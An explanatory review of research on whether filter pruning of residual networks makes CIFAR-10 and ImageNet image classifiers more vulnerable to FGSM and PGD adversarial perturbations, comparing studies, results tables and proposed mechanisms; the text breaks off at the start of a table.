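# Does filter pruning of residual networks make image classifiers more fragile to small adversarial perturbations?

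## Residual networks, filter pruning and adversarial perturbations

Filter pruning shrinks a convolutional neural network by deleting whole filters, the sets of weights that each produce one channel of a layer's output. Engineers usually then train the remaining network a little longer. A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier built of blocks that add their input to their output. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make the classifier give the wrong label. The question is whether pruning makes a ResNet easier to fool in this way, even if it still does well on ordinary images. This has some practical importance because pruned networks tend to run on phones and other small devices, where attackers can access them more easily.

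Published experiments disagree on whether pruning makes networks more fragile. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found that pruned networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images but did worse under attack. Zhong, You and colleagues (2023), in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, reached much the same conclusion after testing more than ten newer methods. By contrast, Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that removing filters from a 56-layer ResNet raised its accuracy under one attack by 3.68 percentage points. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, found that the effect depends on how much one prunes.

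Later work has not settled the question. A review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), found evidence on both sides and criticised the studies favourable to pruning for omitting a standard strong attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) reported that filter pruning made hardly any difference. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which is about reinforcement learning, summarises the work on classifiers as showing that pruning can help. But *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) argues that compressibility reduces robustness to the extent that it lets a network's layers amplify changes in their input more strongly.

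### Filters and residual blocks

A colour image enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Each convolutional layer turns one stack of grids, called channels or feature maps, into another, and each filter in the layer produces one outgoing channel. A filter holds a patch of weights (a kernel), commonly 3×3, for every incoming channel. The layer slides the filter across the incoming channels, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, and adds up the products at each position. With 3×3 kernels, a layer with n incoming channels and m filters therefore has 9 × n × m weights.

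Stacking up more such layers does not reliably give a better classifier. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and their 56-layer network ended up with more errors than their 20-layer one, even on the training images. Their remedy was the residual block:

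y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, and F(x) is the output of two convolutional layers with a step between them that sets negative values to zero. A "shortcut" carries x around these layers, so they only have to learn a correction to it. ResNet-56, which is common in the pruning literature, has 27 of these blocks in three stages. Each layer has 16 filters in the first stage, 32 in the second and 64 in the third, and the feature maps are 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 respectively. The network has about 0.85 million weights.

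Deleting a filter also removes its output channel and, from every filter in the next layer, the kernel that applied to that channel. The result is an ordinary network with narrower layers, which runs faster on ordinary hardware. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) cut 27.6% of the operations in ResNet-56 and measured a 24.4% reduction in running time. Unstructured pruning instead sets individual weights to zero and leaves the layer shapes unchanged, so any speedup depends on special software or hardware.

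A block in the last stage of ResNet-56 with 64 channels throughout has two 3×3 layers. Each layer has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, so the block has 73,728. Deleting 32 of the first layer's filters leaves that layer with 32 × 64 × 9 = 18,432 weights. The second layer keeps all 64 of its filters, but each goes from 64 kernels to 32, so that layer also has 18,432 weights left. Removing half of the first layer's filters therefore halves the weights in the whole block, to 36,864.

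The second layer is harder to prune because the block adds F(x) to x channel by channel. If an engineer deletes filter 17 of the second layer, x still has a channel 17, so the output has to keep it. Removing the channel from the output means removing it from x as well. But x is the output of the previous block, which has its own shortcut, so the channel also has to be removed from every earlier block in the stage. *Group Sparsity* (2020) gives this as the reason many pruning methods cannot handle the second convolution of a ResNet block.

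Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their CIFAR-10 networks by pruning only the first layer of each block. On ResNet-34, a network for the much larger ImageNet collection, they also tried the harder option of removing matching channels from the shortcut and the second layers. Removing 20% of the filters in one stage this way reduced operations by 7.5% and accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, whereas pruning first layers reduced operations by 24.2% and accuracy by about one point. So "filter pruning of a ResNet" often means narrowing the inside of each block while keeping the main path through the network at full width.

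### Train, prune, fine-tune

The usual procedure has three steps: train the full network, delete the filters that seem to matter least, and fine-tune, which means training the smaller network further to recover lost accuracy. Methods differ mostly in how they rank the filters. The simplest criterion, and the one Li and colleagues used, is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights:

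s = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|

The method computes s for every filter in a layer, sorts the filters, deletes those with the smallest sums and copies the remaining weights into a new, smaller network. The rationale is that small weights tend to produce weak feature maps, which the network can do without. Li and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a network without shortcuts. Deleting the smallest filters reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones in most layers, and deleting the largest quickly ruined it. The ranking uses no images, so it takes little computation but doesn't measure how the network behaves under attack.

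Some layers tolerate much more pruning than others. In ResNet-56, the sensitive layers are near the transitions between stages. Li and colleagues skipped six of them and removed 60%, 30% and 10% of the filters from the first layers of the other residual blocks in the three stages, respectively. They then fine-tuned the network for 40 epochs (passes through the training images), a quarter of the original training time. Its test error was 6.94%, compared with 6.96% for the original network. The 6.94% is the lowest error recorded during retraining, so it slightly overstates the method's accuracy. A network of the same reduced shape trained from scratch had an error of 8.69%, so the weights that survive pruning are evidently worth keeping.

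Pruning schedules also vary. Merkle and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving, removed half of the remaining weights, and repeated the cycle up to six times. Jordao and Pedrini mostly pruned in a single round, then fine-tuned for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 using only unmodified images. Zhong and colleagues point out that some authors call a method "one-shot" when it does all its pruning before a single round of fine-tuning, and others when it needs no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning complicates the comparison with the original network because the pruned network then has had more training as well as having fewer filters, and either could change how it responds to an attack.

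### What "50% pruned" can mean

A pruning ratio can be the share of filters, parameters (weights) or operations (the multiplications needed to classify one image) removed. In the worked example above, the engineer deleted 50% of one layer's filters, which removed 25% of the block's filters and half of both its parameters and its operations.

Some studies instead give a compression rate, which is the original size divided by the remaining size. If s is the share of parameters removed, the rate is 1 / (1 − s). Removing half of the parameters gives a rate of 2, removing 75% gives a rate of 4, and a rate of 64 means that 98.4% have been removed.

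The share of parameters that filter pruning removes depends on which layers are pruned. If only the first layers of residual blocks each lose a share p of their filters, those blocks keep 1 − p of their weights. If every layer loses that share, as can happen in a network without shortcuts, a typical layer keeps (1 − p)² of its weights, because it has fewer incoming channels as well as fewer filters.

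| Filters deleted from each pruned layer | Parameters removed if only first layers of blocks lose filters | Parameters removed if every layer loses filters |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% (rate 1.33) | 43.75% (rate 1.78) |
| 50% | 50% (rate 2) | 75% (rate 4) |
| 75% | 75% (rate 4) | 93.75% (rate 16) |
| 87.5% | 87.5% (rate 8) | 98.4% (rate 64) |

These figures leave out the network's input and output layers, which behave a little differently.

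Pruning can also reduce parameters and operations by different proportions. A typical layer in the first stage of ResNet-56 has 16 × 16 × 9 = 2,304 weights and applies them at 1,024 positions, while a typical layer in the third stage has 36,864 weights and applies them at 64 positions. Both layers need about 2.36 million multiplications, but the later one has sixteen times as many weights. Because Li and colleagues pruned the early stages hardest, their ResNet-56 lost 27.6% of its operations but only 13.7% of its parameters.

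The studies at the centre of the dispute measure pruning in different units. Wang and colleagues give the share of parameters removed, Merkle and colleagues give compression rates, and Jordao and Pedrini define their ratio as a share of structures, meaning filters or whole layers. The same figure, such as 60%, may therefore describe very different networks in different papers, and readers need to convert the figures to a common unit before concluding that two results conflict.

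### Perturbations, norms and the margin

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it when it would otherwise get it right. They also found that the same change could make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify it. Research on this puzzle continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) begins with two pictures that look identical to a person but get different labels from the network.

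To say that a change is small, one needs a way of measuring it. Write the perturbation as δ, a list with one number for each colour value in the image; a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. Two measures dominate the literature:

ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. (Some papers write this as ε = 8.) If all 3,072 values in an image move by the full amount, the ℓ2 norm of the change is about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead push just three colour values from one extreme to the other. Because the two budgets allow such different attacks, a network that withstands one kind may not withstand the other.

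A budget fixes the size of the change and asks whether the label survives. One can also turn this round and ask how large a change it takes to alter the label. The smallest such change is the margin. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it for an image x and a classifier k as

Δ(x) = the minimum of ‖r‖₂ over all r such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

The same definition works with other norms. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and the margin is the distance from an image to the nearest border of its region. For a two-class linear classifier, which decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the distance is exactly |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, so the margin depends on both the size of the score and its sensitivity to changes in the input.

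Deep networks have no such formula for the margin, so researchers have to search for perturbations that change the network's prediction. A successful attack shows that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it used, but a failed attack shows very little, since a better search might have succeeded. On one CIFAR-10 network, for example, DeepFool found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, while a cruder method needed about 12%.

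If an attacker could always find the best perturbation, accuracy under attack at budget ε would be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose margin is greater than ε. For correctly classified images, this measure depends only on whether each margin exceeds ε, so pruning could shift many margins without changing accuracy under attack, or change that accuracy considerably while the average margin stays the same.

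### Two standard attacks: FGSM and PGD

The cruder method in that comparison was the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the loss L(θ, x, y), the quantity that training pushes down: it is large when a network with weights θ gives the true label y of image x a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, shows how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

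x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible attack within an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why tiny changes do so much damage. If the gradient has n entries of average magnitude m, the loss rises by ε × m × n. Although each change is tiny, there are thousands of them, and they all increase the loss.

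Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any colour value outside the budget back to its edge, and in practice also keeps the result a valid image. The search often starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many such points and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

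One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained to resist attacks, shows how much the extra steps matter. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Only the search for perturbations improved between these tests. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says that FGSM is designed for speed and should not be expected to find the smallest perturbation that works.

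Both attacks need the network's weights to compute gradients. Other attacks don't need the weights. Decision-based attacks use only the labels that the network returns, and transfer attacks compute the perturbation on a different network and then apply it to the target network.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small on unmodified images:

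minimise over θ: E[L(θ, x, y)]

where E stands for the average over images and their labels. Adversarial training replaces each image with the worst version of it within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The training program runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each update, so training takes several times as long.

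The two procedures produce very different networks. Wang and colleagues trained the same wide 28-layer ResNet both ways on CIFAR-10. Before any pruning, the standard version classified 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.5% under PGD. The version trained against PGD scored 87.3% and 47.1%, respectively. Pruning can barely lower an accuracy that starts at 0.5%, so PGD at that budget is a poor way to compare standard networks before and after pruning.

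Network size matters more for adversarial training than for standard training. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks that learned to classify ordinary images well learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and gave every image the same label. Wider networks did better. The researchers argue that a decision boundary that keeps its distance from every training image has to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes, so a network needs more capacity to represent it.

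## The view that pruned networks are more fragile

People who think pruning makes networks fragile attack a network before and after pruning, using the same perturbation budget. If the pruned version misclassifies more of the attacked images, pruning has done damage that accuracy on clean images doesn't show. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 and believed they were the first to do so. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, cite the 2018 result as evidence that heavy pruning reduces robustness, though they call the findings across studies contradictory.

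### A wide ResNet with 60% of its parameters removed

Wang and colleagues did most of their work on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with three convolutional layers. They ranked all the network's filters in a single list by ℓ1 norm divided by the number of weights in the filter, so that filters of different sizes could be compared. They deleted the lowest-ranked filters in one round and fine-tuned for ten epochs, as long as the original training. They then chose the smallest network that had kept its accuracy. Removing 75% of the parameters lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 98.8%, and accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 from 70.3% to 52.8%.

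They then repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with their wide 28-layer ResNet, WRN-28-4, which has four times the usual number of filters in its blocks. These are the results for standard training:

| WRN-28-4 | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | FGSM, smallest budget | FGSM, middle budget | FGSM, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 95.2% | 66.1% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| Filter pruning | 60% | 94.5% | 49.9% | 30.0% | 21.7% |
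| Unstructured pruning | 94% | 94.7% | 54.9% | 33.1% | 24.0% |

Filter pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and accuracy under attack by between 16 and 23 points. At the largest budget, the pruned network classified only about half as many images correctly as the original. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so chance in the choice of test images could explain a difference of about one point, but nowhere near twenty.

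The budgets are uncertain. The CIFAR-10 table labels them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and these labels seem to be left over from the MNIST table, which has the same ones. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 would let every value move by about 77 of the usual 255 steps. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Wang and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 budget as 8 steps. The version trained against PGD also scored 55.1% at the largest budget, close to the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues got at 8/255, so the largest budget was probably 8/255 too. The mislabelling doesn't affect comparisons within a column, because every network there was tested at the same budget, but it makes it unsafe to compare these percentages with results from other papers.

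The unstructured result suggests that deleting whole filters reduces robustness more, per parameter removed, than deleting individual weights. The network that kept only 6% of its weights did slightly better under attack than the filter-pruned network, which kept 40%. On MNIST, however, the network with 98% of its weights removed did worse than the filter-pruned one, scoring 47.1% against 52.8% at a budget of 0.1.

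The effect is large, but the evidence on residual networks with standard training comes from one architecture and one filter-pruned version of it, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* says that the work went unpublished because its experimental evidence was not strong enough. The study also chose the smallest network that kept its accuracy, so its results describe pruning close to the limit. Engineers may prune this far in practice, but the results don't show what happens to a network that loses only a few filters.

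### A dozen methods on the same networks

Ranking filters by the size of their weights is crude, so a more careful method might avoid the damage. Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2023 by running about a dozen structured pruning methods on ResNet-32, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. Wherever possible, each method started from the same trained network and had about 300 epochs for fine-tuning or retraining. The methods choose filters differently. L1Norm is the method of Li and colleagues, in two variants, A and B. FPGM removes the filters nearest to the geometric median of their layer, on the grounds that the other filters can replace them. LRF removes filters that a linear combination of other filters can replace, and HRank removes filters whose feature maps have low rank and so carry little independent information. SFP sets filters to zero but lets them recover during training.

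The study reports a main pruning ratio of roughly 43.75%, which is best read as the share of operations removed. Nine of the eleven pruned versions of ResNet-56 in the table below lost between 42% and 48% of their operations, and the other two lost 37%. Across all eleven, the share of parameters removed varied more, from 28% to 44%.

For many methods, Zhong and colleagues report several checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved at different points in fine-tuning. Results under attack can vary considerably between them. The table uses the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy, since engineers would normally keep that one.

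| ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | Change from unpruned under FGSM (points) | PGD, ε = 8/255, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 93.24% | 39.64% | – | 42.58% |
| HRank | 92.27% | 19.11% | −20.5 | 32.51% |
| OTOv2, trained from scratch | 91.57% | 23.63% | −16.0 | 25.52% |
| LRF | 93.93% | 25.59% | −14.1 | 34.86% |
| NPPM | 93.55% | 29.07% | −10.6 | 37.12% |
| CC | 94.04% | 29.25% | −10.4 | 37.85% |
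| DHP | 92.42% | 29.93% | −9.7 | 32.56% |
| OTOv2, pruned after training | 93.02% | 40.46% | +0.8 | 41.58% |
| L1Norm-A | 92.44% | 41.00% | +1.4 | 40.76% |
| L1Norm-B | 92.62% | 41.30% | +1.7 | 41.79% |
| FPGM | 93.60% | 43.20% | +3.6 | 43.55% |
| SFP | 93.15% | 43.83% | +4.2 | 44.10% |

Under FGSM, six of the eleven methods lost about 10 points or more, and the other five gained up to 4. LRF, NPPM and CC support the fragility view most strongly, because all three improved clean accuracy yet lost between 10 and 14 points under attack. CC has the highest clean accuracy in the table, so an engineer who chose a method by clean accuracy alone would end up with one of the more fragile networks.

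The PGD results support the fragility view more strongly. Nine of the eleven pruned networks did worse than the original, though three of them by less than two points. This PGD attack is weak because it uses only three steps, so such small differences may mean little.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that carefully designed modern pruning methods are fragile, often more so than older and simpler ones. The ResNet-56 results fit the comparison with older methods fairly well, since L1Norm, SFP and FPGM all date from before 2020. But calling the modern methods fragile is too broad, because every network loses accuracy under attack, including the unpruned one, which drops from 93.24% to 39.64%. Pruning makes a network more fragile only if the smaller network loses more accuracy than the unpruned one, and on ResNet-56 under FGSM that happened with only about half of the methods. The researchers were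 also arguing for their own technique, which deletes groups of kernels instead of whole filters, and they mostly compare methods with each other.

The rest of their data supports the conclusion better than ResNet-56 does. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 for some of the same methods on all three networks was as follows:

| Method | ResNet-32 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 31.35% | 39.64% | 48.83% |
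| LRF | 25.82% | 25.59% | 29.50% |
| CC | 25.26% | 29.25% | 27.31% |
| L1Norm-B | 25.24% | 41.30% | 41.19% |
| FPGM | 29.61% | 43.20% | 52.16% |
| SFP | 30.34% | 43.83% | 53.62% |

On ResNet-32, all the methods from the previous table scored below the unpruned network, though there is no result for HRank. On ResNet-110, nine of the eleven scored below it, and FPGM and SFP scored above it. L1Norm-B matched the unpruned network on ResNet-56 but lost 6 points on ResNet-32 and nearly 8 on ResNet-110, so its ResNet-56 result looks like the exception. Another method, GAL, scored above the unpruned network on all three architectures. But it removed only 22% of the operations from ResNet-56 and 29% from ResNet-110, and on ResNet-32, where it removed 44%, its clean accuracy dropped by 2.5 points.

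The pattern was much clearer with heavier pruning. Zhong and colleagues report results for 25 combinations of a filter- or channel-pruning method and one of the three ResNets at a pruning ratio of about 62.5%. In 24 of them, all except SFP on ResNet-110, the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy did worse than the unpruned network under FGSM at ε = 0.1.

These heavier ratios also allow the fairest comparison with the 2018 experiment. L1Norm-B removed 62% of the parameters of ResNet-56, close to the 60% that Wang and colleagues removed from their wide ResNet with a similar ranking. The network's accuracy under FGSM fell from 39.64% to 32.80%, a much smaller drop than in 2018.

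The ImageNet results also support this view, though the differences are smaller. The unpruned ResNet-50 classified 76.13% of unmodified images correctly and 28.70% under FGSM at ε = 0.01. After FPGM removed 36% of its operations, it scored 75.04% and 25.84%. Networks pruned with two newer methods, DFPC and OTOv2, scored 25.15% and 21.01% under the same attack, with clean accuracies of 73.80% and 75.38%. The SFP network scored 25.82%, but its clean accuracy fell to 58.50%, which made it hardly usable. All four pruned networks also scored below the original at the other two FGSM budgets. Part of FPGM's three-point loss under attack could come from its one-point loss of clean accuracy. OTOv2 is stronger evidence, because its network lost less than a point on unmodified images and almost eight under attack.

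These experiments are good evidence that many pruning methods can reduce accuracy under FGSM in ways that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. They are weaker evidence that deleting filters always does so, since FPGM and SFP repeatedly matched or outperformed the original network on CIFAR-10. Any explanation of the damage must also account for these exceptions.

### Lost capacity as the cause

Wang and colleagues suspected that their pruned networks were more fragile because they had less capacity, meaning that they could represent a smaller range of functions. The idea comes partly from Mądry and colleagues, whose argument about complicated decision boundaries mainly concerns adversarial training. However, Mądry and colleagues also tested networks of different sizes trained only on unmodified images. On MNIST they started with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, then repeatedly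 doubled the network's size. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. In both cases the larger networks resisted one-step attacks better, especially when the perturbation budget was small. One might therefore expect that narrowing a network by deleting filters would make it more fragile.

The unpruned networks in the 2023 comparison fit this idea. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, accuracy is 31.35% for ResNet-32 (about 0.46 million parameters), 39.64% for ResNet-56 (about 0.85 million) and 48.83% for ResNet-110 (about 1.73 million). However, these networks differ in depth, whereas filter pruning changes width.

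Loss of capacity explains the pruned networks' results poorly. FPGM and LRF left ResNet-56 with almost the same number of parameters (0.482 and 0.490 million) and operations. If capacity alone determined fragility, the two pruned networks should have been about equally fragile, but the FPGM network scored 43.20% under attack and the LRF network 25.59%. After pruning with LRF, ResNet-110 still had about a million parameters, more than twice as many as an unpruned ResNet-32, yet it did slightly worse under attack (29.50% against 31.35%).

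Parameter count may be a poor measure of capacity, and width may matter more. In the 2018 experiment, the network that had lost 94% of its individual weights kept all its channels, and it withstood attack better than the one that had lost filters. But this defense of the capacity account requires a measure of capacity that can distinguish FPGM's network from LRF's before either is attacked, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues offer one.

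The methods also differ in more than which filters they remove. LRF, for instance, adds small 1×1 convolutions to the network and uses the original network's outputs to guide retraining. Retraining may itself affect robustness. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* reports that fine-tuning a pruned ResNet-18, originally trained to resist attacks, made robustness deteriorate faster relative to clean accuracy. Fine-tuning doesn't remove any filters, so lost capacity can't explain that effect.

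Some evidence points against the capacity account. Dangarikar and Merkel removed 80% of the individual weights from a small MNIST network trained to resist attacks, and its accuracy under PGD attack fell only from 91.2% to 89.6%. MNIST is an easy task, though, so the network may have had more capacity than it needed. Jordao and Pedrini start from the opposite premise, citing earlier work that attributes adversarial images to the excessive capacity of deep networks, which implies that pruning should help.

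### Reliance on high-frequency detail

Zhong and colleagues suggest a more specific mechanism, involving the kind of image detail that a pruned network learns to use. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the image and carry broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency patterns change sharply from one pixel to the next and carry fine texture and edges. The Fourier transform, written ℱ, computes how much of each pattern an image contains.

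The idea that high frequencies matter for adversarial attacks comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split an image x into two parts by choosing a radius r in the grid of frequencies, where the lowest frequencies are at the centre:

z = ℱ(x)

x_low = ℱ⁻¹(the entries of z within distance r of the centre)

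x_high = ℱ⁻¹(all the other entries of z)

The two parts add up to the original image. To a person, x_low looks much like the original, but x_high is barely recognisable. The researchers found CIFAR-10 images for which a ResNet-18 classified x and x_high correctly but got x_low wrong. They argue that this results naturally from training, which rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

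Suppose a network classifies x correctly but gives x_low a different label. Then x_low is an adversarial example, and its distance from x is the size of the high-frequency part. If the attacker's budget is larger than that distance, the network is not robust on this image. However, removing all the fine detail from an image can be a much bigger change than a typical budget allows. This is still a reason why an attacker might look for weaknesses in detail that people barely notice.

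Wang, Wu and colleagues also looked at the filters themselves. They call a first-layer kernel smooth if its neighbouring weights have similar values, which makes it average over nearby pixels and dampen high frequencies. They found smoother kernels in a network trained against PGD than in a standard one. When they smoothed the first-layer kernels of a standard ResNet-18 without retraining, its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but its clean accuracy fell much more, from 85.6% to 63.1%. They caution that smooth kernels don't always make a network robust.

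Zhong and colleagues apply this to pruning. High-frequency patterns are easy to learn and useful on ordinary images, so a network with fewer weights may depend on them more. On this account, losing capacity does harm by making the network rely more on these patterns. To test the idea, they filtered the CIFAR-10 test images to keep only frequencies above a threshold θ, so higher values of θ left only finer detail. They then measured how many of these images ResNet-56 could still classify. The last column repeats the FGSM results from above.

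| ResNet-56 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 77.05% | 50.77% | 22.79% | 39.64% |
| CC | 80.22% | 57.49% | 25.78% | 29.25% |
| NPPM | 78.08% | 55.47% | 21.92% | 29.07% |
| L1Norm-B | 79.83% | 56.06% | 27.15% | 41.30% |

At θ = 0.5, all three pruned networks beat the original by 5 to 7 points on fine detail alone. Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, so even the unpruned network gets a good deal of information from detail that means little to a person. At θ = 0.7, the difference was smaller, and NPPM fell just below the original.

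This is decent evidence that pruning changes which features a network can use, but it doesn't link that change to fragility. L1Norm-B gained about as much on fine detail as CC at θ = 0.5 and more at θ = 0.7, yet under FGSM at ε = 0.1 it did slightly better than the unpruned network, while CC lost 10 points. At the smaller FGSM budget of 0.01, L1Norm-B lost about two points and HRank, a competitor of CC, lost nearly three. NPPM gained the least on fine detail and was the most fragile of the three. Three pruned networks are too few to show much, and the test leaves out FPGM and SFP, the filter-pruning methods that held up best.

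The test also measures whether a network can recognise an image from fine detail alone, which is slightly different from how much it relies on that detail. A network that can do this may still give more weight to broad shapes when it sees the whole picture. To show that pruned networks depend more on fine detail, one would also need to test them on images without it. Zhong and colleagues show one such case, a frog that a network pruned with L1Norm recognises from its high frequencies but not from its low ones, but they give no such figures for the full test set.

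Attacks can also exploit low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations against a standard network contain more high-frequency content than natural images do, but are spread fairly evenly over the whole spectrum, so removing high frequencies from the input doesn't make a network robust. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) added noise at one frequency at a time to 1,000 correctly classified images and found a standard CIFAR-10 network sensitive to both low and high frequencies. A similar network for pictures of house numbers was sensitive mainly to low frequencies. A pruned network that relies more on fine detail would therefore give attackers one more weakness to exploit, in addition to those that standard networks already have.

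How a network responds to different frequencies also depends on the pruning procedure. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) removed 80% of the individual weights from a convolutional network without shortcuts, then added noise at each frequency. Pruning followed by fine-tuning, and gradual pruning during training, raised the error at more frequencies than the other methods, in some cases by 10 points. Methods that reset part of the training process after each round of pruning, or that searched for a good subnetwork among random weights, lowered the error across much of the spectrum. Because the pruning was unstructured and the noise was not chosen by an attacker, these results are only indirect evidence about filter pruning and adversarial perturbations. Still, they suggest that having fewer weights does not inevitably make a network more sensitive.

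The most direct test of the high-frequency account is a side experiment by Zhong and colleagues. If rough kernels make a network fragile, keeping smoother filters should make it more robust. They modified SFP to consider smoothness alongside its usual criterion and applied it to ResNet-56, but the pruned networks became more fragile. With a tenth of the weight on smoothness, clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.1 fell from 43.83% to 40.64%. FGSM accuracy fell to 37.42% with a quarter of the weight on smoothness and to 19.59% with half, where clean accuracy had also dropped to 81.83%. Smoothness is only a rough measure of how a whole network treats fine detail, particularly beyond the first layer.

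## The view that removing some filters makes networks more robust

Pruning with FPGM or SFP made ResNet-56 slightly more resistant to FGSM, which suggests that removing filters does not always make a network more fragile. Jordao and Pedrini think such gains should be expected. They argued in 2021 that removing a small share of the filters can work as a defense, even if fine-tuning includes no attacked images. They counted pruning as a defense only if it raised accuracy under attack and left accuracy on clean images about the same.

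### Excess capacity and regularization

Researchers who hold this view argue that deep networks have more capacity than they need, and that the surplus helps the attacker. They cite studies in which networks became more robust when they produced their output at an early layer and skipped the rest, which amounts to using a shallower network. They also cite evidence that networks are less vulnerable under strong regularization, which is any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Pruning can regularize a network because having fewer filters leaves it less capacity to memorize individual images, and pruned networks often do a little better on new images than the originals.

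Tian, Arbel and Clark (2019), in *Task-specific Deep LDA pruning of neural networks*, gave a more concrete account of how surplus capacity could help an attacker. A large network may keep many features that have little to do with its task, and each gives an attack another way to push an image across a nearby decision boundary. They pruned filters from VGG-16 and from Inception, a network that applies filters of several sizes side by side, and attacked the original and pruned networks with images computed on a separate ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FGSM lowered the original Inception network's accuracy by 8.1 points and the pruned one's by 7.4. NewtonFool, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an image to lower a network's confidence in its original answer, lowered their accuracy by 6.1 and 3.9 points. These differences fit the account but are small. They did not prune any residual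 networks, and they did not compute any of the attacks on the pruned networks themselves.

The survey *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a related finding from medical imaging that networks designed for large, general image collections had more parameters than the task needed and resisted attacks poorly.

However, among the unpruned networks compared in the previous section, the larger ones resisted one-step attacks better, so capacity in itself doesn't seem to help the attacker. Capacity beyond what the task needs might still do so, but neither Jordao and Pedrini nor Tian and colleagues measure how much of a network's capacity is surplus.

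### Removing a tenth of the filters from ResNet-56

In their main experiment, Jordao and Pedrini took a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, removed 10% of its filters in one round, and fine-tuned it for 200 epochs on clean images. To choose the filters, they used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the combinations of filter outputs most closely related to the class labels, and removed those that contributed least to these combinations. They then attacked the original and pruned networks with FGSM perturbations of up to 8/255, computed separately for each network.

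Accuracy under attack rose from 21.60% to 25.28%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.60 percentage points. The table shows this result and those of the other tests as changes in percentage points from the unpruned network.

| Network | Removed | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | Blur, contrast and similar changes | Occlusion | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
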